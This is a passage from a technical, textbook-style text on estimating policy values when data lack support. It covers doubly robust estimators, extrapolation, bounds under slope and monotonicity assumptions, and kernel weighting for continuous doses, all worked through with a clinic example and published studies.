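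For the three groups, an analyst could report that the drug raised recovery by 0.157 (standard error 0.041) among the 70% of patients in groups 2 and 3, and that the analysis excluded group 1, where only 2% of patients took the drug and the estimated effect was −0.40 with a standard error of about 0.21. The average effect is −0.01 with no cutoff, 0.157 with any cutoff between 0.02 and 0.2, and 0.10 with a higher cutoff, which leaves only group 2.

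## Filling the gap with an outcome model

Trimming and overlap weighting give results only for the patients whom the records cover. An analyst who still needs the value of "always A" for the whole clinic has to supply a recovery rate for severe patients on A. That rate usually comes from an outcome model, a formula fitted to the records that predicts the result from the case and the action. The model returns a number for any pair of case and action, including pairs that never occurred, and its output doesn't show which pairs those are.

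### The doubly robust estimate and its error

Write m̂(x, a) for the model's prediction. The outcome-model estimate, which machine-learning researchers call the direct method, averages the predictions over the recorded cases, using the actions that the target policy would take:

V_OM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) m̂(xᵢ, a)

This estimate doesn't use propensities, but any error in the predictions goes straight into it. The doubly robust estimate adds a correction based on residuals, the differences between actual and predicted results:

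V_DR = V_OM + (1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π̂₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × [Yᵢ − m̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)]

Here π̂₀ is the estimated propensity. If the predictions are too low for some kind of patient, the residuals are positive on average and raise the estimate. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, trace this formula to Cassel, Särndal and Wretman's 1976 work on surveys. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao independently proposed a more general version in 1994.

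To find the average error, suppose the analyst fitted both models to separate records, and let m(x, a) be the true average result. Cases of kind x receive action a with probability π₀, so the correction for that pair averages

π(a | x) × [π₀(a | x) / π̂₀(a | x)] × [m(x, a) − m̂(x, a)]

The outcome-model estimate was already off by π(a | x) × [m̂(x, a) − m(x, a)]. Adding the two and summing over all pairs gives

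error = Σₓ P(x) Σₐ π(a | x) × [m̂(x, a) − m(x, a)] × [1 − π₀(a | x) / π̂₀(a | x)]

The first bracket is the error of the outcome model and the second is the relative error of the propensity. If either is zero for every pair, the whole error is zero, which is why statisticians call the estimate doubly robust. If both are small, their product is even smaller. For example, if a prediction is 0.1 too high and the estimated propensity is 0.5 when the true value is 0.45, the resulting error is 0.01.

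This protection fails where the true propensity is zero. The second bracket then equals 1, whatever positive propensity the analyst estimated, and the outcome model's error enters the estimate in full. Nobody of that kind received the action, so there is no residual to correct the prediction.

For example, suppose a model for the clinic predicts a recovery rate on A of 0.7 for mild patients, whose true rate is 0.8, and 0.6 for severe patients. The outcome-model estimate of "always A" is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.67. Among 1,000 patients, the 350 mild ones on A have an average residual of 0.1 and a weight of 2, so the correction adds 70 / 1,000 = 0.07 and the estimate becomes 0.74. This corrects the prediction for mild patients but does not change the 0.6 for severe patients. Some analysts normalize the weights in the correction, which would add 70 / 700 = 0.10 and give 0.77. In effect, this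 raises the prediction for severe patients to 0.7 because the prediction for mild patients was too low.

Sachdeva and colleagues propose a more direct combination, which uses importance weighting for supported actions and adds predicted rewards only for unsupported ones. In the clinic this gives 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.6, again 0.74. It has the advantage of showing exactly how much of the answer comes from the model, which here is 0.18 of the 0.74.

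### Models that fit equally well

The 0.6 for severe patients comes from the equal-margin assumption used earlier, but others are just as easy to write down.

| Assumption about A compared with B | Severe patients' recovery on A | Value of "always A" |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the same number of percentage points | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Multiplies the odds of recovery by the same factor | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Prevents the same share of failures | 0.67 | 0.76 |
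| Helps mild patients but prevents every severe patient from recovering | 0 | 0.56 |

A standard logistic regression without an interaction term would give the second row. All four models reproduce the clinic's three observed recovery rates exactly because each has three adjustable numbers, so goodness of fit can't distinguish them. More records wouldn't help, and neither would cross-validation, which tests predictions on withheld records of the same kind. The doubly robust estimates are the same as the models' own (0.74, 0.75, 0.76 and 0.56) because the residuals average zero in every group.

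The closeness of the first three values isn't evidence for any of them, because they all assume that A's advantage carries over to severe patients in some form. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, call accurate extrapolation of this kind a "strong and unverifiable assumption". An analyst can at least report how wrong the extrapolation would have to be to change the decision. "Always B" is worth 0.64, so "always A" is better if more than 27% of severe patients would recover on A. A doctor may be able to judge whether that is likely without an opinion on odds ratios.

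### When both models are wrong

Kang and Schafer's article is best known for simulating what happens when positivity holds but some propensities are very small. They estimated the average of an outcome that was missing for about half the people. This is the same problem as estimating the value of "treat everyone", with responding in place of receiving the treatment. The true average was 210, with people who responded averaging 200 and the others 220.

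Four independent, normally distributed variables determined both the outcome and the chance of responding. The analyst saw only distorted versions of these variables, such as exp(z₁/2) in place of z₁, and fitted an ordinary linear regression for the outcome and a logistic regression for the propensity. Both models were wrong but looked reasonable. In one sample of 200 people, the outcome model explained 81% of the variance and the residuals showed no obvious problem.

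Over 1,000 samples of 1,000 people each, the typical error was 1.7 for the outcome model alone, 12.1 for normalized importance weighting, and 157 for the doubly robust estimate. With only 200 people per sample, the last two had smaller typical errors, 8.4 and 13.0. With 1,000 people and at least one of the two models correct, the doubly robust estimate's typical error was below 1.8.

The error formula explains the collapse. If the true propensity is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.001, the second bracket is 1 − 10 = −9, so the correction replaces the outcome model's error with one nine times as large in the opposite direction. Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) reran the simulation in *Comment*, one of the published replies, and found a more extreme case, in which one person received a weight of 17,068 instead of 38.7. The doubly robust estimate in that sample was −2,213.

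Robins and colleagues, who had already warned about highly variable weights, argued that the outcome model had done better by luck. The underlying variables predicted the outcome almost perfectly, and the wrong linear model happened to extrapolate well to people unlike those who responded. They tested this by showing the analyst outcomes only for people who had not responded in the original simulation, while keeping the same covariates and the same two kinds of wrong model.

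| Estimator, 1,000 people per sample | Typical error, original | Typical error, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Importance weighting, normalized | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| Doubly robust, standard form | 83.9 | 3.4 |
| Doubly robust, outcome model fitted with the importance weights | 3.3 | 3.1 |

In the reversed version, every doubly robust estimator they tried beat the outcome model alone. (The 83.9 differs from Kang and Schafer's 157 because a few extreme samples dominate both figures. Removing two of the 1,000 samples cut the variance from 6,854 to 890.) The form in the last row avoided extremely large errors in both versions, although its bias was considerable in each.

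In another reply, *Comment*, Tsiatis and Davidian (2007) describe the dispute as one between two schools of statistics, one that models the outcomes and one that weights the records. With real data an analyst can't tell which of the two simulations is the better guide. Robins and colleagues therefore advise against relying on any single estimator when weights vary this much. They say the analyst should either not attempt the estimate or repeat it with many outcome models and many propensity models. If one of the propensity models is right, the doubly robust estimates that use it should agree in large samples whichever outcome model they use. Likewise, if one of the outcome models is right, the estimates that use it should agree whichever propensity model they use.

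That check presupposes positivity, and it would mislead in the clinic. Even with exactly correct propensities, the estimate ranges from 0.56 to 0.76 across the four outcome models, so the check would reject a correct propensity model. It would also accept all four outcome models, including the one in which A stops every severe patient from recovering, because the estimate from each is the same whichever propensity model is used.

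### Extrapolating with care

Some gaps give an analyst more information than the clinic's two categories do. Another clinic scores severity from 0 to 10 and gives A to everyone who scores up to 6 and B to everyone else. Recovery on A falls from 0.84 at a score of 0 to 0.60 at 6, and the decline steepens steadily from 0.02 to 0.06 per point over that range. Recovery on B is 0.52 just above 6 and falls by 0.04 per point from there. The records can't show how patients above 6 would fare on A, but each of the following assumptions gives an answer.

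| Assumption about A above a score of 6 | Recovery at 7 | Recovery at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at its level at 6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Follows the best straight line through the data | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Keeps steepening at the same pace | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Beats B by the same margin as at 6 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Falls no faster and no slower than it did somewhere below 6 | 0.54 to 0.58 | 0.36 to 0.52 |

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, note that many flexible methods make such assumptions without stating them. For example, tree ensembles, which average many decision trees, predict a constant level outside the data, as in the first row. An analyst who chooses one to avoid assuming a straight line is still assuming that the outcome stays constant there.

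The first three answers differ by about 0.06 at a score of 7 and by 0.29 at 10, even though the straight line is never more than 0.02 off where there are data. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) proves that inferences farther from the data depend more on the choice of model, and recommends checking whether a question lies inside the convex hull of the data. With one covariate, the hull is the range from the lowest to the highest observed value. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Here the analyst should draw the hull around the patients who received A, which puts both 7 and 10 outside it.

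The check assumes that outcomes behave predictably between observed points. If only patients scoring 0 to 2 and 5 to 6 had received A, a score of 4 would be inside the hull even though no comparable patient had received A. The check can also be far too strict. With yes-or-no covariates, any combination that doesn't occur in the data lies outside the hull, however many similar patients there are. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, accept that their measure may be too conservative for someone who knows the form of the outcome function, but argue that researchers usually don't know it.

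It also helps to test the extrapolation at a score where recovery is known. A straight line fitted only to scores from 0 to 4 predicts 0.65 at a score of 6, where recovery is actually 0.60. This error is a reason to distrust the line at 7. It is weaker evidence about 10, which is twice as far from the data as 6 was in this test.

**Limits on slopes.** The last row of the table uses Pfister and Bühlmann's own assumption, that the outcome function is no more extreme outside the data than inside. In its simplest form, the slope in each direction has to stay between the smallest and largest slopes observed. For a point x beyond the edge x₀ of the data,

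m(x₀) + s_min × (x − x₀) ≤ m(x) ≤ m(x₀) + s_max × (x − x₀)

With slopes between −0.06 and −0.02, the range at 10 runs from 0.36 (0.60 − 0.24) to 0.52 (0.60 − 0.08). Where there are data, both limits equal the ordinary estimate, so the analyst doesn't have to decide beforehand where support ends. The method can also limit higher derivatives. Limiting the curvature instead of the slope shrinks the range at 10 to the single value 0.31, because the curvature below 6 is constant. That value lies outside the range from the slope limits, so the two versions can't both be right, and only knowledge of the illness could justify choosing one.

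**Uncertainty that grows with distance.** A Gaussian process treats the unknown curve as random, with nearby points strongly correlated and distant points nearly independent, so predictions become less certain farther from the data. Suppose we assume a long-run average of 0.74, a standard deviation of 0.1 around it and a correlation that falls by 10% with each point of severity. If recovery on A is known exactly up to 6, the 95% interval is 0.53 to 0.70 at a score of 7 and 0.50 to 0.80 at 10. The interval widens as it should, but its center rises from 0.61 to 0.65 because predictions drift back toward the assumed average. The model therefore predicts that sicker patients do better, and its interval at 10 excludes 0.31 and 0.46. The wider interval is reliable only if the assumed average and correlations hold in the gap.

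Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018), in *Estimating Population Average Causal Effects in the Presence of Non-Overlap*, use separate models for the regions with and without overlap. They wanted to estimate the effect of natural gas compressor stations on cancer deaths across 978 counties in the American Midwest, where trimming would have removed counties that regulators care about. A point on the propensity scale counts as having overlap if enough exposed and enough unexposed counties lie close to it. In the region with overlap, a tree ensemble estimates each county's effect. A smooth curve called a spline then extends the trend in those effects to the remaining counties, where the estimates are more uncertain. The method assumes that the trend continues. It also assumes that every county could have had either exposure and that the gap arose by chance, so it is not designed for a rule like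 the clinic's.

**Kernel smoothness.** In *Kernel-based off-policy estimation without overlap*, Mou, Ding and colleagues (2023) assume that the outcome function belongs to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a family of functions with a built-in measure of roughness, and that its roughness is below some limit. Their estimator fits a function to the records while penalizing roughness, then averages its predictions. It doesn't need propensities. They prove that under the same assumption no other method can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor, even if the propensities are known.

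In their main illustration, a covariate runs from 0 to 1 and the importance weights grow like 1/(1 − x)² near the upper end. The mean squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/4), and a simulation gave an exponent of −0.76. Halving the typical error takes about 6.3 times as much data, whereas importance weighting with equally heavy-tailed weights (γ = 1.5 in the earlier notation) needs eight times as much. Smoothness therefore helps, but the scarcity of data near the upper end still slows learning. Khan and colleagues point out that this theory requires every propensity to be above zero, however small.

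**Mechanistic models.** An analyst who knows how a treatment works can simulate the missing cases. Pfister and Bühlmann give the example of using the gravitational constant, measured in a laboratory, to calculate the energy needed for a rocket launch. They contrast this with applying the results of a drug trial in adults to infants, where nobody fully understands the mechanism. The earlier calculation with the blood marker was a small model of this kind. If A normalizes the marker in 60% of severe patients instead of 90%, their simulated recovery rate drops from 0.65 to 0.50 and the value of "always A" drops from 0.755 to 0.71. The simulation assumes that each step of the mechanism operates in the missing cases at the rates the analyst supplies.

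### Comparing cases at a rule's boundary

A strict rule allows each patient only one treatment, but it also gives different treatments to nearly identical patients on either side of the cutoff. In the clinic with severity scores, the recovery rate is 0.60 for patients just below 6, who receive A, and 0.52 for patients just above 6, who receive B. If the small difference in severity is negligible, A raises the recovery rate by 0.08 relative to B for patients at the cutoff. Social scientists call this a regression discontinuity design.

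*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to several actions and to rules produced by machine learning. It replaces the propensity with the rule's average probability of giving an action over a small neighborhood of each case. For action A, this average is 1 deep inside the region where the rule always gives A and 0.5 on a smooth border between A and B. Cases whose averages for two actions are both strictly between 0 and 1 form the local sample for comparing those actions. The analyst needs to know the rule well enough to compute what it would do for slightly different cases.

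The local comparison depends on continuity, meaning that average potential outcomes don't jump at the boundary. Continuity would fail if doctors nudged scores below 6 for patients they expected to do well on A. Evaluating an arbitrary policy requires the much stronger assumption that the difference in outcome between any two actions is the same for everyone. Under this assumption, Narita and colleagues start from the average result under the existing rule and add the estimated difference for each case that the new policy would treat differently. This produces the fourth row of the table, where the recovery rate on A is 0.44 at a score of 10.

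If the differences aren't constant, the estimate still holds for people at the boundary, so it suits small changes to a rule. Predicting the effect of moving the clinic's cutoff from 6 to 6.5 means applying the 0.08 estimate to patients much like those compared, while predicting the effect of abolishing the cutoff means applying it more widely, including to patients four points away. Narita and colleagues used their method on data from Mercari, an online marketplace that offered coupons according to a strict rule, and predicted that offering them to more customers would raise revenue by more than the coupons cost. That prediction is more trustworthy the more closely the additional customers resemble those at the old boundary. The original clinic recorded only "mild" or "severe", so it has no patients near a boundary to compare. If its doctors had assigned those labels from a numerical score,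 recovering the score would make a local comparison possible, provided that some mild patients scored close to the cutoff.

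## Reporting bounds instead of a single number

An analyst with no patients near a boundary and no reliable outcome model can still use the records to report bounds on a policy's value. That value is the sum of the contributions from supported and unsupported actions. The analyst estimates the supported part with any of the usual methods, then calculates the smallest and largest amounts the unsupported part could add.

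In the clinic, this gives the same ranges reported earlier. The value of "always A" is between 0.56 and 0.86. The value of "always B" is 0.64, so the effect of "always A" relative to "always B" is between −0.08 and 0.22. Both ranges are 0.3 wide because 30% of patients have no support for A.

Each end of the range also has sampling error. With 1,000 patients and importance weighting, the standard errors are about 0.028 for the lower end and 0.016 for the upper. The true value can't be close to both ends when they are this far apart, so a method by Imbens and Manski allows for error in only one direction at each end. It extends the range at each end by 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96, which gives a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.89. A larger sample would shrink these margins, but the interval would never be narrower than 0.3.

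### When bounds can exclude zero

Robins in 1989 and Manski in 1990 independently derived worst-case bounds that assume neither positivity nor unconfoundedness. Without unconfoundedness, mild patients who received A may differ from mild patients who received B, so the analyst doesn't know how anyone would have done on the other treatment. In the clinic, 28% of all patients took A and recovered, and 65% took B. The recovery rate if everyone took A could be from 0.28 to 0.93. The same reasoning for B gives 0.395 to 0.745, so the effect of A relative to B lies between −0.465 and 0.535.

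When outcomes range from 0 to 1, these bounds always have a width of 1 and include zero. No patient's record shows both potential outcomes, so the data can't rule out that every patient would have had the same outcome on either treatment.

Bounds for missing support still assume unconfoundedness and are wide only where support is missing, so they can exclude zero. If only 10% of the clinic's patients were severe, "always A" would be worth between 0.72 and 0.82 and "always B" would be worth 0.68, so A would be better whatever it did for severe patients. With the recovery rates in the clinic's records, this is true whenever fewer than one patient in six is severe.

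### Treating thin support as no support

Bounds can also help when the propensities are positive but tiny. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, let the analyst choose a threshold c and act as if propensities beyond it gave no support at all. Let e be the propensity of treatment, and let m₁(x) and m₀(x) be the average results with and without treatment. The part that the analyst estimates is

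ψ(c) = E[m₁(x), counted only where e > c] − E[m₀(x), counted only where e < 1 − c]

If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the average effect for everyone is between ψ(c) − P(e ≥ 1 − c) and ψ(c) + P(e ≤ c). The width of this interval is P(e ≤ c) + P(e ≥ 1 − c), the share of people whose propensities are at or beyond the threshold. Trimming would exclude these people, but the bounds include them and use the outcomes recorded for them. For example, a patient who was very unlikely to get the drug still helps to show how people fare without it.

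Raising c widens the gap but reduces sampling error, because the estimated part no longer depends on cases with huge weights. Suppose that only 3% of the clinic's patients were severe and that 1% of those received A, with a recovery rate of 0.6. With 1,000 patients, the efficiency bound implies a 95% interval for "always A" about 0.13 wide. If the analyst does not estimate how severe patients respond to A, the gap is 0.03 and the whole interval is about 0.10 wide. With 100,000 patients, the ordinary interval would be about 0.013 wide and the one that includes the gap about 0.037, so the ordinary estimate would be better.

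The best threshold therefore falls as the sample grows. Ignoring some constants, the width is the gap plus a term proportional to 1/√(nc). If propensities near zero are spread evenly, the gap is proportional to c, and the width is smallest when c shrinks like n^(−1/3). The width then shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes eight times as much data. If tiny propensities are more common than that, the efficiency bound for the average effect is infinite, but the bounds for a fixed threshold can still be estimated at the usual rate.

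With a sharp threshold, someone whose estimated propensity moves from just below c to just above it switches abruptly from the bounded part to the estimated part, but the standard theory for confidence intervals requires smooth changes. Susmann and colleagues therefore replace the step with a ramp that is 0 up to c and reaches 1 a little above it. A person halfway up the ramp counts as half supported, and the worst case applies to the other half. The ramp never rises above the step, so the smoothed bounds are at least as wide as the original ones and still contain the true effect.

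The method computes intervals for a grid of thresholds and ramp widths, so the analyst doesn't have to settle on one threshold. It widens the intervals just enough so that they all hold at once. The analyst can then take the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. With 162 combinations, the widening raised the usual multiplier of 1.96 only to about 2.1.

In one simulation, a tenth of people had propensities below 0.02 or above 0.98, and treatment raised the success rate by 0.227. With 100 records, the intervals from the bounds and from a doubly robust estimate had almost the same average width (0.51 and 0.52), but the bounds detected the effect in 34% of samples and the doubly robust estimate in 51%. With 1,000 records, the bounds gave an average width of 0.21 and detected the effect in 100% of samples, while the doubly robust estimate gave an average width of 0.90 and detected it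 in 57%. The doubly robust intervals grew on average because a larger sample is more likely to include somebody with an enormous weight. In a typical sample they were still slightly narrower than the intervals from the bounds, with a median width of 0.19.

### Right heart catheterization and five other datasets

Susmann and colleagues also analyzed the heart-catheter data from earlier sections, which cover 5,735 patients, 2,184 of whom had the procedure within 24 hours of admission. After adjustment for 72 covariates, the interval for the effect on 30-day survival ran from −0.10 to −0.03. If unconfoundedness holds, the procedure lowered survival by 3 to 10 percentage points on average among all patients, including those with almost no comparable cases. An ordinary doubly robust interval ran from −1 to 1, which covers every possible effect.

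The alternative can do better than that contrast suggests. On the same data, Dorn's version of the doubly robust estimate implies that mortality rises by roughly 2.6 to 9.6 points, nearly the same interval. The advantage of the bounds is that they would remain valid if some patients had no chance of getting the procedure, or no chance of avoiding it.

The next table compares the two intervals in all six datasets, with every outcome rescaled from 0 to 1. The catheter row differs slightly from the main analysis because it uses a single ramp width.

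| Treatment and outcome | Records | Interval from bounds | Doubly robust interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job training, earnings | 445 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Quitting smoking, weight | 1,566 | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Small classes, math scores | 3,781 | 0.01 to 0.03 | −1 to 1 |
| Legislator's race, reply to an email | 5,593 | −0.34 to 0.40 | −0.39 to 0.27 |
| Heart catheter, survival | 5,735 | −0.11 to −0.03 | −1 to 1 |
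| Defendant's sex, custody | 16,973 | 0.09 to 0.15 | −1 to 1 |

The bounds lost little precision where overlap was good and were much narrower in three datasets. They were wider in the study of legislators, where only 7% of cases were "treated" and many people fell beyond the thresholds. The class-size data come from a randomized experiment, so their extreme weights probably reflect the fitted propensity model more than a real lack of overlap.

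All of these bounds require limits on the results, or at least on their averages. A recovery rate must be between 0 and 1, but a hospital bill has no obvious maximum, and a generous guess at one would make the range very wide. An analyst can also use expert judgment to assume a range narrower than the worst case. If doctors are confident that between 30% and 80% of the clinic's severe patients would recover on A, the value of "always A" is between 0.65 and 0.80, so even its lowest value is above the 0.64 for "always B".

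### Limiting how fast results can change

Worst-case bounds treat a case just outside the supported region like one far away from it. Khan and colleagues narrow them with the same kind of slope limit that Ma, Huang and Namkoong use. Under this assumption, called Lipschitz continuity, any two cases x and x′ satisfy

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

where m is the average result under the action, d is a measure of distance between cases, and L is the steepest slope allowed. For example, if L is 0.5 per unit, a case 0.4 units from a supported case with a mean of 0.7 has a mean between 0.5 and 0.9. A second supported case, 0.2 units away with a mean of 0.55, limits it to between 0.45 and 0.65. Both limits apply, so the answer is between 0.5 and 0.65.

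Khan and colleagues bound a policy's value with a pair of linear programs, which are optimization problems with a linear objective and linear constraints. The unknowns are the mean outcomes of the recorded cases. If a case is supported, its mean must equal a fitted outcome model's prediction. Every pair of cases, supported or not, must also obey the slope limit. One program finds the smallest total that the unsupported cases could contribute under the target policy, and the other finds the largest.

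With n records there are about n²/2 pairs, and solving such a program by general methods could take on the order of n⁵ steps. But an unsupported case never tightens the limits on another unsupported case. Suppose two unsupported cases are 0.3 and 0.4 units from the supported case with a mean of 0.7, and 0.2 units from each other. The direct lower limit for the farther case is 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Going through the nearer case gives 0.7 − 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.45, which is weaker. By the triangle inequality, a detour can never be shorter than the direct route, so this always happens. The solution is therefore a simple formula:

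lowest m(x) = the largest value of m̂(x′) − L × d(x, x′) over all supported cases x′

The upper bound is the smallest value of m̂(x′) + L × d(x, x′) over x′. If results have a minimum and a maximum, the analyst truncates the bounds at those values.

In large samples, these are the narrowest bounds the slope assumption allows, as long as the outcome model is accurate where there is support; it need not be accurate elsewhere. But the bounds can converge slowly. With five covariates, halving the typical error can take about 128 times as much data. Khan and colleagues leave confidence intervals for future work.

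### Two tests with known answers

Khan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of 1,299 yeast proteins in four classes. Each action was a guess at a protein's class, and a correct guess earned a reward of 1. The target policy guessed at random with probabilities from a logistic regression. The logging policy did the same but never guessed a class whose probability was below 0.05.

A slope limit of 1 contradicted the fitted outcome model in almost every sample of 3,000 records, so no bounds existed. With a limit of 3, the range came within 0.01 of containing the true value in 65% of samples of 1,000 and 97% of samples of 10,000. Bounds that assumed only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, which was true by design, came that close in 75% and 99% of samples. Sampling error in the supported part therefore explains most of the misses. In a simplified version with yes-or-no covariates and a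 limit of 1, the average width was 0.0031 with 1,000 records and 0.0017 with 3,000. Intervals from an earlier method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, designed for choosing policies, were 43% to 58% wider.

The other test used an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page, which featured news articles at random. Khan and colleagues considered policies that show any article to users who score above a cutoff on one covariate, and only a favored half of the articles to everyone else. They kept only the visits possible under a cutoff of 0.5 and used them to evaluate lower cutoffs. Under a lower cutoff, users who scored between it and 0.5 could see articles that such users were never shown in the kept visits.

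| New cutoff | Cases without support | Reduction in width from a slope limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |

The reduction is relative to bounds that assume only that clicks are 0 or 1. It is largest for a cutoff of 0.40 because unsupported users are then closest to supported ones. Compared with the original random data, the outcome model alone overestimated the click rates. With larger slope limits, the ranges consistently overlapped the 95% confidence intervals from the random data.

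### Choosing the slope and the distance

The weakness of this method is that someone has to choose L. The records provide only a minimum for L, the steepest slope of the fitted model between supported cases, because results may change faster where there are no data. Even that minimum depends on the type of model, since a model built from decision trees changes in jumps and can have very steep slopes.

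L also has no meaning until the analyst defines the distance between cases. If cases differ in severity and age, the analyst has to decide whether one point of severity counts as much as one year of age or ten. The definition should reflect which differences matter for the outcome, but the analyst can't determine that from the records for the unsupported region.

Khan and colleagues therefore advise against committing to one value of L. Like Ma, Huang and Namkoong, they look for the largest L that still supports the decision. For instance, someone might adopt the cutoff of 0.30 on Yahoo's front page only if at least 4.5% of users would click. The bounds guarantee this as long as L is at most 0.5, so the decision depends on whether 0.5 is a believable maximum for the slope.

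In the clinic with severity scores from 0 to 10, there are no data on A above a score of 6, where its recovery rate is 0.60. The recovery rate on B is 0.48 at 7 and 0.36 at 10. At 7, A is better if its recovery rate falls by less than 0.12 per point above 6, which is twice the steepest decline seen below 6. For A to be better at 10, its rate must fall by less than 0.06 per point, which is exactly the steepest decline seen. Since the decline was still getting steeper at 6, the case for A is reasonable at 7 and weak at 10.

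### Monotonicity and the assignment of peer reviewers

Another way to narrow the range is to assume monotonicity, meaning that the average result never falls, or never rises, as some covariate increases. If sicker patients never do better on A, recovery on A above a score of 6 is at most 0.60. This gives no new lower limit, because there are data on only one side of the gap. A gap between two observed scores would get both an upper and a lower limit. In the original clinic, the same assumption caps severe patients' recovery on A at the 0.8 seen in mild patients and lowers the top of the range for "always A" from 0.86 to 0.80.

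*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) applies worst-case, slope and monotonicity bounds to real decisions. Computer science conferences use software that assigns papers by combining reviewers' bids with the similarity between each paper and the reviewer's own publications. Some also randomize the assignment to stop groups of reviewers from colluding. That randomness lets researchers evaluate other assignment rules from the same reviews, but a rule that weights bids and similarity differently may choose reviewer-paper pairs that had no chance of occurring under the original assignment.

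The study covered a workshop (95 papers, 35 reviewers) and the AAAI 2022 conference (8,450 papers, 3,145 reviewers). Saveski and colleagues measured quality by reviewers' ratings of their own expertise on the paper. They chose the slope limit L so that fewer than 10%, 5% or 1% of comparisons between observed reviews exceeded it, which gave values of 30, 50 and 300 at the workshop. Even values this large can give useful bounds, because the typical unsupported pair was only 0.0014 units from an observed one. At that distance, a limit of 30 allows a difference of about 0.04 on the four-point scale, and a limit of 300 allows about 0.4.

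For monotonicity, they assumed that a pair at least as high as another on every score would produce at least as good a review. Among the comparisons that could test this, about 80% at the workshop and 76% at AAAI were consistent with it. Ties count as consistent, so this support is weaker than it sounds. But individual ratings are also noisy and can break the rule even if averages follow it. The method adjusts the observed ratings as little as possible to fit the assumption, then computes the bounds. Khan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, later argued that fitting and bounding in a single step gives worse bounds than doing them separately.

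At the workshop, the original rule gave text similarity and bids equal weight. Raising the weight on text to between 0.75 and 0.9 significantly improved reviewer expertise, even under worst-case bounds. Above 0.9, many pairs lacked support, the intervals were wide under every assumption, and the outcome models disagreed with one another. At AAAI, so many pairs lacked support when the weight on text varied that the worst-case bounds were uninformative, and the analysis relied on stronger assumptions. Saveski and colleagues concluded that more weight on text similarity improves reviews and that randomization reduces their quality only slightly.

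### Deciding with a wide range

A common objection to bounds is that they are too wide to guide a decision. The clinic's director has to choose a treatment for severe patients, and a range from −0.08 to 0.22 doesn't show which treatment is better. Narrowing the range requires assumptions, and a table can show how the range changes with each one.

| Assumption about severe patients on A | Value of "always A" | Effect against "always B" |
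|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 to 0.86 | −0.08 to 0.22 |
| Do no better than mild patients on A | 0.56 to 0.80 | −0.08 to 0.16 |
| Between 30% and 80% recover | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Do no better than mild patients on A and no worse than on B | 0.71 to 0.80 | 0.07 to 0.16 |

The director can see that monotonicity in severity isn't enough to favor A, but that the doctors' estimate of 30% to 80% is just enough. The last row deserves suspicion because A is already better for mild patients, so assuming that it is no worse for severe ones guarantees that A comes out ahead.

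Wide bounds may also matter less once the director considers other policies. "A for mild, B for severe" has full support and a value of 0.71, which beats "always B" by 0.07 without any assumption about severe patients on A. (Choosing the policy with the best lower bound is one systematic way to make such decisions.) The bounds can't show whether giving A to severe patients as well would be better still. That would help only if more than half of them recovered on A, and the worst-case range for their recovery rate runs from 0 to 1.

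## Continuous doses and very large sets of actions

The clinic had two treatments, so an analyst could count how many patients of each kind received each one. Counting fails when the action is a dose, because hardly any two patients receive exactly the same amount. It also fails when a website can recommend any of thousands of items, because the log has few or no records of most of them. In both cases, the analyst has to learn about one action from records of similar ones, and the methods differ mainly in which actions they treat as similar.

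### Estimating the result of a single dose

Suppose a hospital gives a drug in varying doses, and among patients of the same kind the doses follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 mg and a standard deviation of 5 mg. The probability that a patient receives exactly 55 mg is zero. For doses, the propensity π₀(a | x) is therefore a density, the probability per milligram near a given dose. At 55 mg the density is about 0.048, so roughly 4.8% of these patients receive a dose within half a milligram of 55 mg. Positivity requires the density to be above zero at the dose being evaluated for every kind of patient.

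Even with a positive density, the analyst has to assume that average results change gradually with the dose in order to identify the result at a particular dose. If the recovery rate were different at exactly 55 mg and nowhere else, the records would look the same, because nobody received exactly that dose.

Kernel weighting uses this assumption directly. To estimate the average result if everyone received dose a, it gives a patient who received dose A the weight

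w = K((A − a) / h) / [h × π₀(A | x)]

K is the kernel, a function with total area 1 that gives most of its weight to doses near a. The bandwidth, h, sets how far a dose can be from a and still count. The simplest kernel equals 1/2 when A is within h of a and 0 otherwise, so the estimate uses only patients whose doses fall in a window around the target dose.

For example, suppose recovery peaks at 0.80 at a dose of 55 mg, and is lower at other doses by 0.01 times the squared distance from 55 mg, measured in milligrams. The table shows how well an analyst with 1,000 patients and normalized weights could estimate the 0.80.

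| Window around 55 mg | Patients in the window | Bias | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ± 0.25 mg | 24 | 0.000 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| ± 1 mg | 97 | −0.003 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| ± 2 mg | 193 | −0.013 | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| ± 4 mg | 385 | −0.053 | 0.025 | 0.059 |

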